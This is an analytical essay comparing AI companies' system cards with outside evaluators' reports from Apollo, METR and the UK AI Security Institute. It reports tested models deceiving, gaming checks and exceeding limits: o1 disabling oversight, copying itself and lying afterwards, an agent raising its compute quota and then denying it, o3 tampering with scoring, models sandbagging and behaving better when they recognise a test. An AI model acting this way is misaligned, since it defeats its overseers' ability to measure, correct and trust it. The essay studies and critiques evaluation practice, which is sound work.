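OpenAI also included Apollo's main reservation about the favourable result. GPT-5 regularly reasoned about what a grader wanted or what a typical test looked like. Apollo said this made it harder to tell a model that is not inclined to deceive from one that avoids deceiving in order to pass the test.

The card offers some evidence that awareness of being tested affected GPT-5's behaviour, since the model showed awareness less often in the runs where it acted covertly. Apollo Research reran the analysis with better grading and no longer drew that conclusion. GPT-5 recognised a test of its alignment in 14.4% of all samples and 7.2% of those with covert actions, but the gap came from mixing different environments. If a model rarely notices the test and often deceives in one environment, but often notices and rarely deceives in another, the pooled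 results will link awareness to honesty even if noticing the test has no effect on behaviour.

Within most individual environments, Apollo found no significant link between GPT-5 recognising an alignment test and acting covertly. In one, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly when it recognised the test, apparently because it reasoned more deeply about the ethical conflict in those runs. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere, but it no longer considered the correlation clear evidence of this. OpenAI added a section to the card in April 2026, but the passage on Apollo still gives the old interpretation.

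### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, quotes Apollo's preliminary findings. On Apollo's tests, a snapshot of the model engaged in strategic deception 0% of the time, compared with up to 12% for other models. It referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some tests, it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested. Apollo therefore could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rates of deception.

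If the 58% comes from the same runs as the 0%, stated awareness alone cannot explain the 0% deception rate, because the snapshot also did not deceive in the 42% of runs where it made no unambiguous reference to a test. For awareness to explain those runs, the snapshot would have to have recognised some tests without clearly saying so. The 0% also cannot cover everything Apollo tried, because Apollo reported sandbagging, as well as rare covert subversion when it strongly prompted the snapshot to pursue a goal.

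Anthropic described Apollo's findings as generally consistent with its own understanding of the model. It discussed the model's awareness of being tested separately and at length, calling it an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes the card's blunter statement that the model would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test.

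Even so, Anthropic concluded that the model's awareness of being tested did not undermine its evidence that the model was generally very safe. It argued that the model had behaved similarly in late training, in tests and in pilot use inside and outside the company. It added that many of its less obvious scenarios had never triggered this awareness.

Anthropic also had some experimental evidence from its automated audit, in which another model rejected unrealistic messages before they reached Sonnet 4.5. This filter reduced awareness of being tested by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. If those are relative changes and the effect is linear, removing all the awareness would increase misaligned behaviour by about 20%, far too little to cancel the improvement of more than 50% that Anthropic reported over Claude Sonnet 4. The projection is crude, because the filter removed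 the most obvious clues and may have left plenty of unstated awareness, but it supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the other arguments do.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because of evaluation awareness. It received an early checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. In preliminary testing, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time to develop. It said the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

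Time was also a factor, because the model's awareness of being tested made Apollo's existing tests uninformative and Apollo could not quickly build better ones. Anthropic was already correcting the published card on February 6, less than two weeks after Apollo received the second checkpoint. The summary does not mention whether Apollo asked for more time.

Anthropic introduced the summary by saying that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results" and that Apollo had co-written and endorsed the text. The quoted phrase is slightly softer than Apollo's conclusion, because an inconclusive test can still provide some evidence, and Apollo wanted readers to give this one no weight. The difference does little harm when Apollo's text follows immediately. Anthropic could have quoted only the finding of no egregious misalignment, which would have been accurate but badly misleading.

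The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model and got a very different impression of its awareness. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 was "not consistently forthright about this awareness", which is a problem for evaluators who measure awareness by what a model writes.

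### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model was its first not to sandbag on any of Apollo's relevant tasks. On one task, it scored 99.6% despite an incentive to score below 50%. OpenAI qualified this result by reporting that in 52% of the samples with the incentive, the model showed at least moderate awareness of being in an alignment test, and in some it explicitly named a sandbagging test. Without the incentive, the figure was 0%, so the incentive itself seems to have revealed the test.

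In the same passage, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples on an impossible programming task from Apollo, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not excuse this result by calling the test artificial. Apollo found no deceptive actions on its other covert-action tasks, and no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models.

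Apollo reached a similar overall verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI reported that 16% of Sol's samples contained stated awareness of being tested, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. It warned that the lower rate was not clearly an improvement, because Sol might have been less aware of the tests or might only have shown its awareness less.

That warning could have been stronger. It does not mention that Apollo could not read Sol's chain of thought, which could by itself make awareness harder to see. In the same card, OpenAI did warn that the AI Security Institute had fuller access to Sol's reasoning than to that of older models. OpenAI's April card also gave GPT-5.5's rate of awareness as 22.1%, about half the July card's figure for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo may have changed its tests, its grading or the checkpoint, but a reader who compared the figures across cards would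 see a false trend.

Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra can be discounted both as artificial and as recognised tests. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, lists Apollo's finding that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of cases as part of the "strong evidence of misalignment" from outside evaluations. On its own, such a low rate in a simulated research task is weak evidence of a serious problem. The low rate is not very reassuring either, given how often Astra suspected a test. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so counts of how often it says it suspects a test may miss more cases than they used to.

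Apollo's list of cards is incomplete and has no Anthropic model after Opus 4.6, so it is unclear whether Apollo tested later Claude models. Awareness of being tested has remained an issue for Anthropic, which reported in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that stated awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models but had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects".

### The case for discounting an artificial test

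The argument from artificiality usually runs as follows:

1. The evaluator chose situations in which misbehaviour would help the model reach its goal.
2. Real users rarely create such situations.
3. Therefore the model will misbehave less often in ordinary use than in the test.
4. Therefore the result is little cause for concern.

Evaluators readily accept that their tests are artificial. In its report on Sonnet 4.5, the AI Security Institute said that its absolute numbers did not indicate rates in normal deployment and that readers should compare models instead.

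The second premise is weaker than it looks, because companies may well give AI agents single-minded goals. Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench 2 to measure business skill by having a model run a simulated vending machine business. The prompt says that the model will be judged solely on its bank balance after a year, and a real company could easily write a similar one. Opus 4.6 got the best score yet, partly by colluding on prices and lying to suppliers. It also promised one customer a $3.50 refund and then reasoned about whether to skip the payment.

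Anthropic noted that the prompt's wording was unusually direct, and said it was not certain what role this had played. It then warned developers to be careful when telling Opus 4.6 to maximise one narrow measure of success. This is the best use of a test's artificiality in these cards, because Anthropic drew advice for customers from it. Anthropic had made a similar observation about Apollo's tests of Opus 4, which used toy company names, but mainly to say that it was less sure of the risk.

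The argument fails at the step from 3 to 4. A rare behaviour can still matter if it is harmful enough or if enough people use the model. GPT-5's 20.7% is a poor forecast of how often it will falsify logs, but a company that plans to give it a strong goal and a reporting duty should take the number seriously.

### The case for discounting a recognised test

This argument has fewer steps:

1. The model recognised that someone was testing it.
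2. Models behave better when they recognise a test.
3. Therefore the low rate of misbehaviour understates the problem.

Evidence for the first premise comes mostly from what models write, which can mislead whether or not they mention a test. Opus 4.6 could recognise tests without mentioning them. GPT-5.6 Sol often mentioned a test but misunderstood it, and on one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments it was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands a test may change its behaviour in ways unrelated to what the evaluator is measuring.

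The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Apollo saw the expected pattern in some tests of Sonnet 4.5 but no consistent pattern in GPT-5. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, summarises a study of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The training substantially reduced scheming, but this partly reflected the model's awareness that it was being tested.

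Recognising a test could also make a model look worse. Anthropic suggested that its earlier models may have realised that some tests were fictional and "played along". A model that takes a blackmail scenario for a story may go ahead with the blackmail. This theory is convenient for Anthropic, whose earlier model had blackmailed people in such tests, but it is plausible, so awareness of a test does not always indicate hidden misbehaviour.

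Experiments can settle whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour better than correlations can. Apollo proposed making some versions of a test more obvious than others, or inserting and suppressing thoughts about being tested. Anthropic reports related experiments in the Opus 4.6 card, in which it inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeated some of its alignment tests.

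### Whether developers discount good results too

The recent cards mostly apply these arguments to favourable results as well as unfavourable ones. A developer that used them only against bad results would dismiss a high rate of deception as artificial but accept a low one at face value. OpenAI published the awareness caveats on its favourable results for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic applied a similar caveat to its own tests of Sonnet 4.5. It saw only two deceptive actions across about 52,000 prompts from its expanded blackmail and sabotage suite, but added that awareness made it harder to predict what the model would do in more realistic settings.

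For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic did not publish full results from the same suite because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour. Test awareness mostly casts doubt on good scores, so Anthropic probably withheld flattering results. Publishing them with the reason for discounting them would have been better still, since readers could then have judged for themselves.

OpenAI was slower to discount good results on the grounds that a test was artificial. If an invented scenario cannot show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, it cannot show that the model is safe there either. In one of OpenAI's own tests, models faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking nearby infrastructure. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI now warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. It expanded its discussion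 of such limitations on September 9, six days after it released Astra.

In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the best defence of the developers. Some tests contain no clue that they are tests, because the model could easily meet an identical situation in deployment. Sonnet 4.5 improved on those too, so awareness of being tested is unlikely to be the main reason for its better scores. Mowshowitz grants that awareness had at least some effect in many places, including some where the card does not mention it.

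OpenAI has since put more weight on evidence of this sort. It simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from real work inside the company, which avoids much of the artificiality. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the less severe flags were almost as common as before, and suggests that OpenAI may be training away particular symptoms.

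The reply works well for ordinary dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, because everyday work offers constant opportunities for it. It works less well for scheming, because a model doing routine programming seldom learns that it is about to be replaced or that a false log would save its employer. Good behaviour in routine work therefore reveals little about how the model would act in those situations. Evaluators have to invent them, and the more tempting they make them, the more likely the model is to notice that it is being tested.

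## Fuller or differently framed accounts by the evaluators

When evaluators publish their own reports, they usually include more than the developer did. If OpenAI's system card leaves out something in METR's report, the reason may be limited space rather than disagreement. An evaluator's account can add detail, emphasise different points or reach a different judgement, and showing each of these requires different evidence.

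An evaluator's account only adds detail to a system card if it describes methods, examples or secondary results without changing the card's claims. To confirm this, a reader has to check that each claim appears in the evaluator's text at about the same strength. The extra material also should not change anyone's conclusion.

A system card and an evaluator's own report can contain the same facts but differ in where they place them, how much space they give them and how they word them. One may open with a fact that the other mentions near the end or describes more mildly. A practical test of whether the emphasis differs is whether someone who read only the system card would name the same main finding as someone who read only the evaluator's report.

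An evaluator and a developer judge a model differently only if they give conflicting answers to the same question about the same version, or give the same answer with clearly different confidence. Accounts that cover different versions or questions can both be right. Apollo's follow-up on Claude Opus 4 comes close to disagreeing with Anthropic's claim that the released model was in line with its peers. None of OpenAI's cards for o1, o3 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max conflicts as sharply with what the evaluators wrote.

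### Apollo's o1 results

OpenAI published its launch-day system card for o1 in December 2024, the same week as Apollo's paper on in-context scheming. The two describe overlapping experiments. Apollo left files where the model could find them, showing, for example, that its developers were monitoring it or planned to replace it. Apollo then recorded whether the model tampered with its supervision, tried to copy itself or lied.

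| | OpenAI's card | Apollo's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | o1 is capable of in-context scheming, but unlikely to cause a catastrophe by it | Five of six leading models, including o1, are capable of in-context scheming |
| Numbers | Tried to disable oversight in 5% of cases and to copy itself in 2%; covertly manipulated data in 19% | After scheming, o1 kept up the deception in over 85% of follow-up questions |
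| Caveats | Apollo saw only summaries of o1's reasoning; some prompts pressed the goal strongly | Most scheming followed a strong nudge, but rare cases did not |
| Tone | Frank about the behaviour, calm about the danger | A warning that scheming had become a concrete concern |

The card emphasizes that o1 seldom tried to disable its oversight, while the paper's summary emphasizes that o1 rarely admitted to scheming. Both are accurate, since a model can scheme in one run in twenty and then lie about it nearly every time.

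OpenAI did not always choose the milder version. The 19% figure is arguably the most worrying of the three rates, because it comes from cases where the prompt did not press the goal strongly. The launch-day card also reported that when Apollo questioned o1 after the oversight and copying tests, the model denied its actions or invented an explanation about 99% of the time. Because OpenAI was describing only its own model, it left out the finding that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta could scheme too, which made o1 look more unusual than it was.

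OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reported that both of these newer models scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests, though they still deceived people at times. In one test, an agent was given 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and, when an administrator asked about it, said it had stayed within the original limit.

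### METR on o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI introduced the METR passage in the same card as "OpenAI's summary of the report", so readers knew who had chosen the words.

| | OpenAI's card | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | More capable than other public models and than METR's earlier trend predicted | Time horizons about 1.8 times (o3) and 1.5 times (o4-mini) that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet; o3 was prone to sophisticated cheating |
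| Numbers | Time horizons of about 1h30m and 1h15m; cheating in roughly 1% of o3's attempts | Cheating in 1% to 2% of o3's attempts |
| Caveats | Earlier checkpoints, 15 days of work, sandbagging might go unnoticed | Relatively short testing time and simple agents, so higher scores were possible |
| Tone | Even, with general advice about better testing | More worried about the cheating and about the limits of the test |

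OpenAI reported the cheating prominently, directly after the main result, and included an example in which METR asked o3 to make a calculation run faster on a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 attempts, the model successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run. The example is useful because it shows that the rate on this task was about 21%, far above the average of 1%.

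METR judged that o3 cheated even when it clearly understood that neither the user nor OpenAI wanted it to. OpenAI described the tampering without making that judgement. The difference matters because clearer instructions may help a model that has misunderstood a task but will do little for one that knows what the user wants and cheats anyway.

OpenAI reported without comment that METR had 15 days to test o3, while METR called the time short and said that more work on the agents might have raised the scores. Fifteen days was ordinary compared with METR's later evaluations. It had three weeks for GPT-5, two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and ten business days for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR's complaint is therefore better read as a criticism of how pre-release testing usually works than as evidence that OpenAI rushed o3 in particular.

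OpenAI's and METR's accounts agree on the danger o3 poses. OpenAI reported that METR did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk from o3, and added METR's view that testing a fully trained model can give only limited assurance. It also reported that METR had seen no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but might not have been able to detect it there. The main omission was a plain statement that o3 could probably have scored higher.

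Shortly before o3 came out, OpenAI had defended the length of its safety testing in response to press reports that it had cut the time for it. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, told reporters that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. It also rejected a former employee's criticism of testing unfinished checkpoints, saying that these were nearly identical to the final models.

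That reply was about OpenAI's testing in general and does not answer METR's point very well. Automation lets a company run its own tests faster, but an outside group still needs time to learn how a new model behaves and to build a good agent around it. The claim about checkpoints is more relevant, since METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models, but readers had no scores from the final versions to check it against.

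### METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs, in November 2025. When it runs out of room in its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), it can condense its earlier work and continue, which OpenAI calls compaction. METR's findings are in section 5.1.3.6 of OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025).

| | OpenAI's card | METR's report |
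|---|---|---|
| Headline | In line with expectations; further development unlikely to enable full research automation or rogue replication within six months, unless the trend breaks | The same, with a warning that METR could not rule out such a break |
| Numbers | 50% time horizon of 2h42m (75 to 350 minutes), unlikely to reach 20 hours in six months | The same, plus an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes and an upper projection of 13h25m by April 2026 |
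| Caveats | METR may not have made full use of compaction | A possible bug, weak evidence on sandbagging, unverified assurances, no assessment of alignment |
| Tone | Settled | Reassuring, but open about what could be wrong |

The differences here are mostly added detail. METR listed four checks on whether it was badly underestimating the model. OpenAI listed three of them together and covered the fourth, on whether a different scaffold would help, a few paragraphs earlier.

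OpenAI's wording on this point was slightly more favorable to its own product than METR's. OpenAI wrote that METR had not found the model to perform significantly better with compaction. METR's preliminary finding was that the two alternative scaffolds it tried, one of them OpenAI's Codex, would do worse than its usual one. With Codex, the estimated time horizon fell below an hour. However, METR had not run the scaffolds on identical tasks and suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work.

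OpenAI also reported METR's view that its treatment of cheating had not unfairly penalised the model, but gave no numbers. METR published enough for readers to see how far the estimate moved:

| How METR scored the tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, with cheating as failure | 2h42m |
| Leaving out seven tasks that seemed faulty | 3h28m |
| Counting cheating as success | About 3h50m |
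| Leaving out the seven tasks and counting cheating as success | About 5h15m (2 to 17.4 hours) |

The most generous method nearly doubled the estimate, but METR still considered the result far from concerning. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, the same proportion as the other model's, so the comparison between the two did not change. OpenAI's one-line version summarized these findings fairly.

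#### How METR projected the trend

OpenAI gave the 20-hour limit without explaining where it came from. METR repeatedly resampled its measurements of OpenAI's earlier models to produce many plausible pairs of a current time horizon and a growth rate, then projected each pair forward. It started each projection 60 days early in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before the release. For each future date, it took a value higher than 97.5% of the projections.

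The calculation gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of it would stay below 20 hours, and OpenAI supplied confidential information that made METR more confident in that limit. METR argued that 20 hours would not be enough for either danger. It said a tenfold speed-up of AI research would need nearly full automation of engineering, because checking and correcting a model's code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

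METR added that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. This one seems to have been reasonably accurate. In June 2026, shortly after the six months ended, METR's standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours, although METR did not consider that number robust.

#### Two weeks, and a bug

According to the card, METR's work "spanned 2 weeks" and used the locked (final) checkpoint. METR's timeline shows that it had this checkpoint for only a week before sending OpenAI a preliminary report. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and the later one on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the later checkpoint was final, and on November 12 that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent its preliminary report on November 14.

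METR collected its main results after the warning about the bug, so they came from at most a week of work before publication on November 19. Any new results in the preliminary report came from about two days of work. Some supporting evidence came from the early checkpoint, including 11 of the 31 reasoning records METR read from its AI research tasks and three of the five attempts at each of two very long programming projects. The model failed all ten attempts at those projects, as GPT-5 had.

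A reader of the card would assume that the final model was tested for two weeks. OpenAI could have corrected that impression in one sentence. The bug is the most important thing it left out. None of this shows that the result was wrong, and METR did not suggest that it was.

#### Assurances and sandbagging

METR and OpenAI reported the same facts but framed OpenAI's assurances differently. METR treated these assurances, including one that the company did not rely on the model for critical safety work, as unverified assumptions on which it had to trust OpenAI. OpenAI listed them among the evidence for METR's conclusion, and wrote that it "also confirmed" that the results were in line with expectations and that METR was not missing key information.

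OpenAI reported METR's belief that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, had not significantly affected the results. But METR also wrote that its evidence was weak and that it was "not as confident as we'd like to be". It had examined 81 records of the model's reasoning, and its monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, all of them false alarms. METR held the conclusion less firmly than OpenAI's account suggests, which is the closest the two texts come to a difference in judgement.

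Apollo's findings in the same card make METR's hesitation more relevant. Apollo reported that the model strategically sandbagged more often than GPT-5 on some tasks. The two evaluators' findings are compatible because Apollo builds tests in which a low score would benefit the model, while METR mostly used ordinary programming tasks. But Apollo's results show that the model would sometimes underperform on purpose when it had a reason to. OpenAI placed the two findings in separate sections without connecting them.

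OpenAI also did not mention that METR had not assessed the model's alignment. Readers could infer this from the list of what METR did study, and Apollo's section partly covers alignment.

### METR on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's early documents contain hardly anything about METR to compare with METR's own accounts. The June 2024 *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reported in one sentence that METR had done an initial exploration of the model's capabilities relevant to autonomy. The October addendum for an upgraded model with the same name said that Anthropic had "collaborated with METR to conduct an independent assessment". Neither sentence gives a result.

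The February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a section on third-party assessments. It covers all of them in less than a page, since the table of contents lists the next section as starting on the same page. In the launch announcement, Anthropic credited unnamed "external experts".

In a January 2025 report, METR wrote that it had failed to find significant evidence of dangerous capabilities in the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reached a similar conclusion on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in an April report. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done impressively on some AI research tasks where it could see its score as it worked, and METR warned that such abilities needed close monitoring. In 2026, METR saw the same strength in Claude Mythos 5.1, which did best on tasks with a clear score.

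Readers had to look outside Anthropic's addenda to learn what METR had found about both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the earliest public evidence came from METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which METR compared with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before publishing a report on the Claude model.

These documents are also vague about when METR did its tests. The June sentence shows that METR had tried the original model by the time Anthropic published the addendum. In October, Anthropic called the US and UK government institutes' work "pre-deployment testing" but did not use that phrase for METR's. METR's *Evaluation reports* page labels all of its Claude reports "Partnership", which means the company cooperated, but not necessarily before release.

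Anthropic had no obligation to publish METR's results, and METR called these evaluations preliminary. But a company that names an outside evaluator without giving its findings can benefit from the evaluator's reputation whatever the findings were. A consistency statement at least commits the company to a claim readers can check.

METR has continued to publish some Claude results only on its own site. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November refers readers to an online dashboard for measurements of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its list of evaluation reports includes neither model. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it measures public models when it has capacity, sometimes well after release, and skips some entirely. The lack of a METR publication about a model is therefore a poor reason to infer that something went wrong.

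### Timing and press coverage

An account published weeks after a launch cannot help people decide whether to trust the model on its first day. The table compares the models' release dates with the dates of the evaluators' accounts. The release dates of the two 2024–25 Claude updates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models.

| Model | Release or card | Evaluator's account | Gap |
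|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | June 2024 | METR, October 30, 2024 | About four months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | METR, January 31, 2025 | 101 days |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | Apollo's paper, December 2024 | Same week |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | METR, April 4, 2025 | 39 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | METR, April 16, 2025 | None |
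| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 18 or 19, 2025 | METR, November 19, 2025 | One day at most |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 | METR, June 26, 2026 | None |

OpenAI's online o3 card is dated March 1, 2024, more than a year before the model came out, so anyone using that date would calculate a 13-month delay that did not happen. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card is dated November 18, but OpenAI's main website lists it under November 19.

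METR's March 2025 research paper on time horizons gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of around 50 minutes. The paper appeared about three weeks after the model's release and two weeks before METR's report. Readers looking for an evaluator's earliest finding may need to check its research papers as well as its reports.

Journalists may not use an evaluator's account even when the evaluator publishes it promptly. The day after METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, eWeek's *OpenAI Makes Coding Leap With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Launch* (2025) described the model largely from OpenAI's announcement. A time horizon that follows the trend is unlikely to make general news, but more specialised commentary, such as the post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, picked up METR's measurement, reporting a new high on "the famous METR graph".

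METR published its account of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and two specialist outlets based their stories on METR's account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the cheating METR's key finding. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the failed measurement in its headline and credited OpenAI with describing similar behaviour in the card.

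OpenAI had used milder language for that behaviour than METR, which wrote of cheating and concealing misbehaviour. In passages that Transformer quoted, OpenAI called Sol "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals" and attributed the problem to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. OpenAI also provided a measurement that METR could not have made from outside. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI called this rate low in absolute terms but acknowledged that it was higher than for earlier models.

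Journalists can also overstate an evaluator's finding. METR compared Sol only with public models it had run on one scaffold, but both outlets left out this condition. Transformer did report METR's more favourable view that detecting such open misbehaviour was a good sign about OpenAI's monitoring. It contrasted this view with Apollo's finding that Sol mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, and with the warning about that finding in OpenAI's card.

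## Approval rights, confidentiality and redaction

Readers can use an evaluator's own report to check a system card, but the developer often has some control over that report. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report on November 14, 2025, and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing it five days later. Apollo published its comparison of two versions of Claude Opus 4 with Anthropic's permission. How far readers can trust such reports depends partly on what the developer could remove or forbid, and on whether the evaluator may disclose this.

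### What a developer can control

A developer first decides what an evaluator can see. OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one with fewer safeguards. Two evaluators of the same model may get different access. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, states that METR and Apollo had been using models' reasoning traces in OpenAI's evaluations since GPT-5. But when the two evaluated Sol soon afterwards, METR could read the chain of thought and Apollo could not.

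Confidentiality agreements limit what the evaluator may reveal. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. It also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. A journalist who asks METR whether it is testing a particular unreleased model should therefore get neither a confirmation nor a denial.

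A developer may also have the right to decide whether the evaluator's text appears at all. Its review may be limited to trade secrets, in which case the company can remove details that would help competitors or attackers, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, but must leave in the evaluator's judgement, even if it is unwelcome. A broader review also lets the company object to the judgement itself. One way to tell which kind a contract allows is to ask whether the evaluator could still publish an unwelcome conclusion after taking out every secret.

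OpenAI's communications and legal teams both had to approve METR's posts. Lawyers and security staff can recognise trade secrets, but a communications team usually looks after a company's reputation. The communications staff may only have been coordinating the launch, but their involvement makes it harder to assume that the review was only for trade secrets.

### METR's notes on independence

OpenAI had to approve METR's GPT-5 report in August 2025. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong:

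- further details and exact wording from the "assurance checklist", METR's questions to OpenAI about the model and OpenAI's answers
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1

Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato also thought the review was reasonable for a public text that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

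The checklist is probably the most important item, because METR's confidence in its results depended partly on OpenAI's answers. Readers could see a summary of those answers, but not the details or the exact wording. These can matter because a company can truthfully say that it knows of no evidence against a result when it has hardly looked for any. The missing context about the interim report might have shown what OpenAI knew six days before it released GPT-5. Sato's list lets readers consider such questions themselves, which they could not do if METR had only said that the redactions were minor.

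METR attached nearly identical notes on independence to its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Sol note, METR said that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI required approval because it had shared sensitive information with METR. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidentiality and intellectual property issues, "rather than approving conclusions about safety or risk". METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and no other changes it considered problematic. It could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that relied only on information that was now public.

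METR noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to stop it from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore wrote that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". It still considered the work an excellent step forward, and wanted to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship.

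OpenAI's legal right to approve publication covered much of the interesting material in the Sol report. METR could have repeated its time horizon tests on the public model and published the results without permission, but its overall verdict and its comments on the model's behaviour both relied partly on what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI still approved a post that described the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which is good evidence that its reviewers did not remove criticism in this case. Because OpenAI had described similar behaviour in its own card, the approval is weaker evidence of how its reviewers would treat a finding it had not already made public.

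### Anthropic's rights to edit and to veto

METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 also begins with a note on independence, but the terms are different. METR said that, as with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic could edit METR's draft and METR signed off on the final text. The June page on METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 does not begin with such a note.

According to METR, Anthropic's right to edit extended beyond confidential information, so it was broader than the check that METR and OpenAI had informally agreed on. However, METR had to sign off on the text, and Anthropic could not present it as METR's if METR rejected it. In the arrangement with OpenAI, METR published on its own site and OpenAI held the right of approval.

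Anthropic had a stronger right over another METR text that autumn, a review of part of the company's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto its publication and redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR clarified the text and changed some wording in response to the company's feedback, but changed no conclusions.

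Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future because they had begun their review before Anthropic announced a new policy on October 15. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic also gave the team company hardware and a place to work.

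Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve fully, because a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers would find it difficult to continue if the company withdrew them. METR has its own funding, so losing access would end the assessment without threatening the organisation.

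### The rules for the Frontier Risk Report

In the spring, METR had tried giving companies less control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

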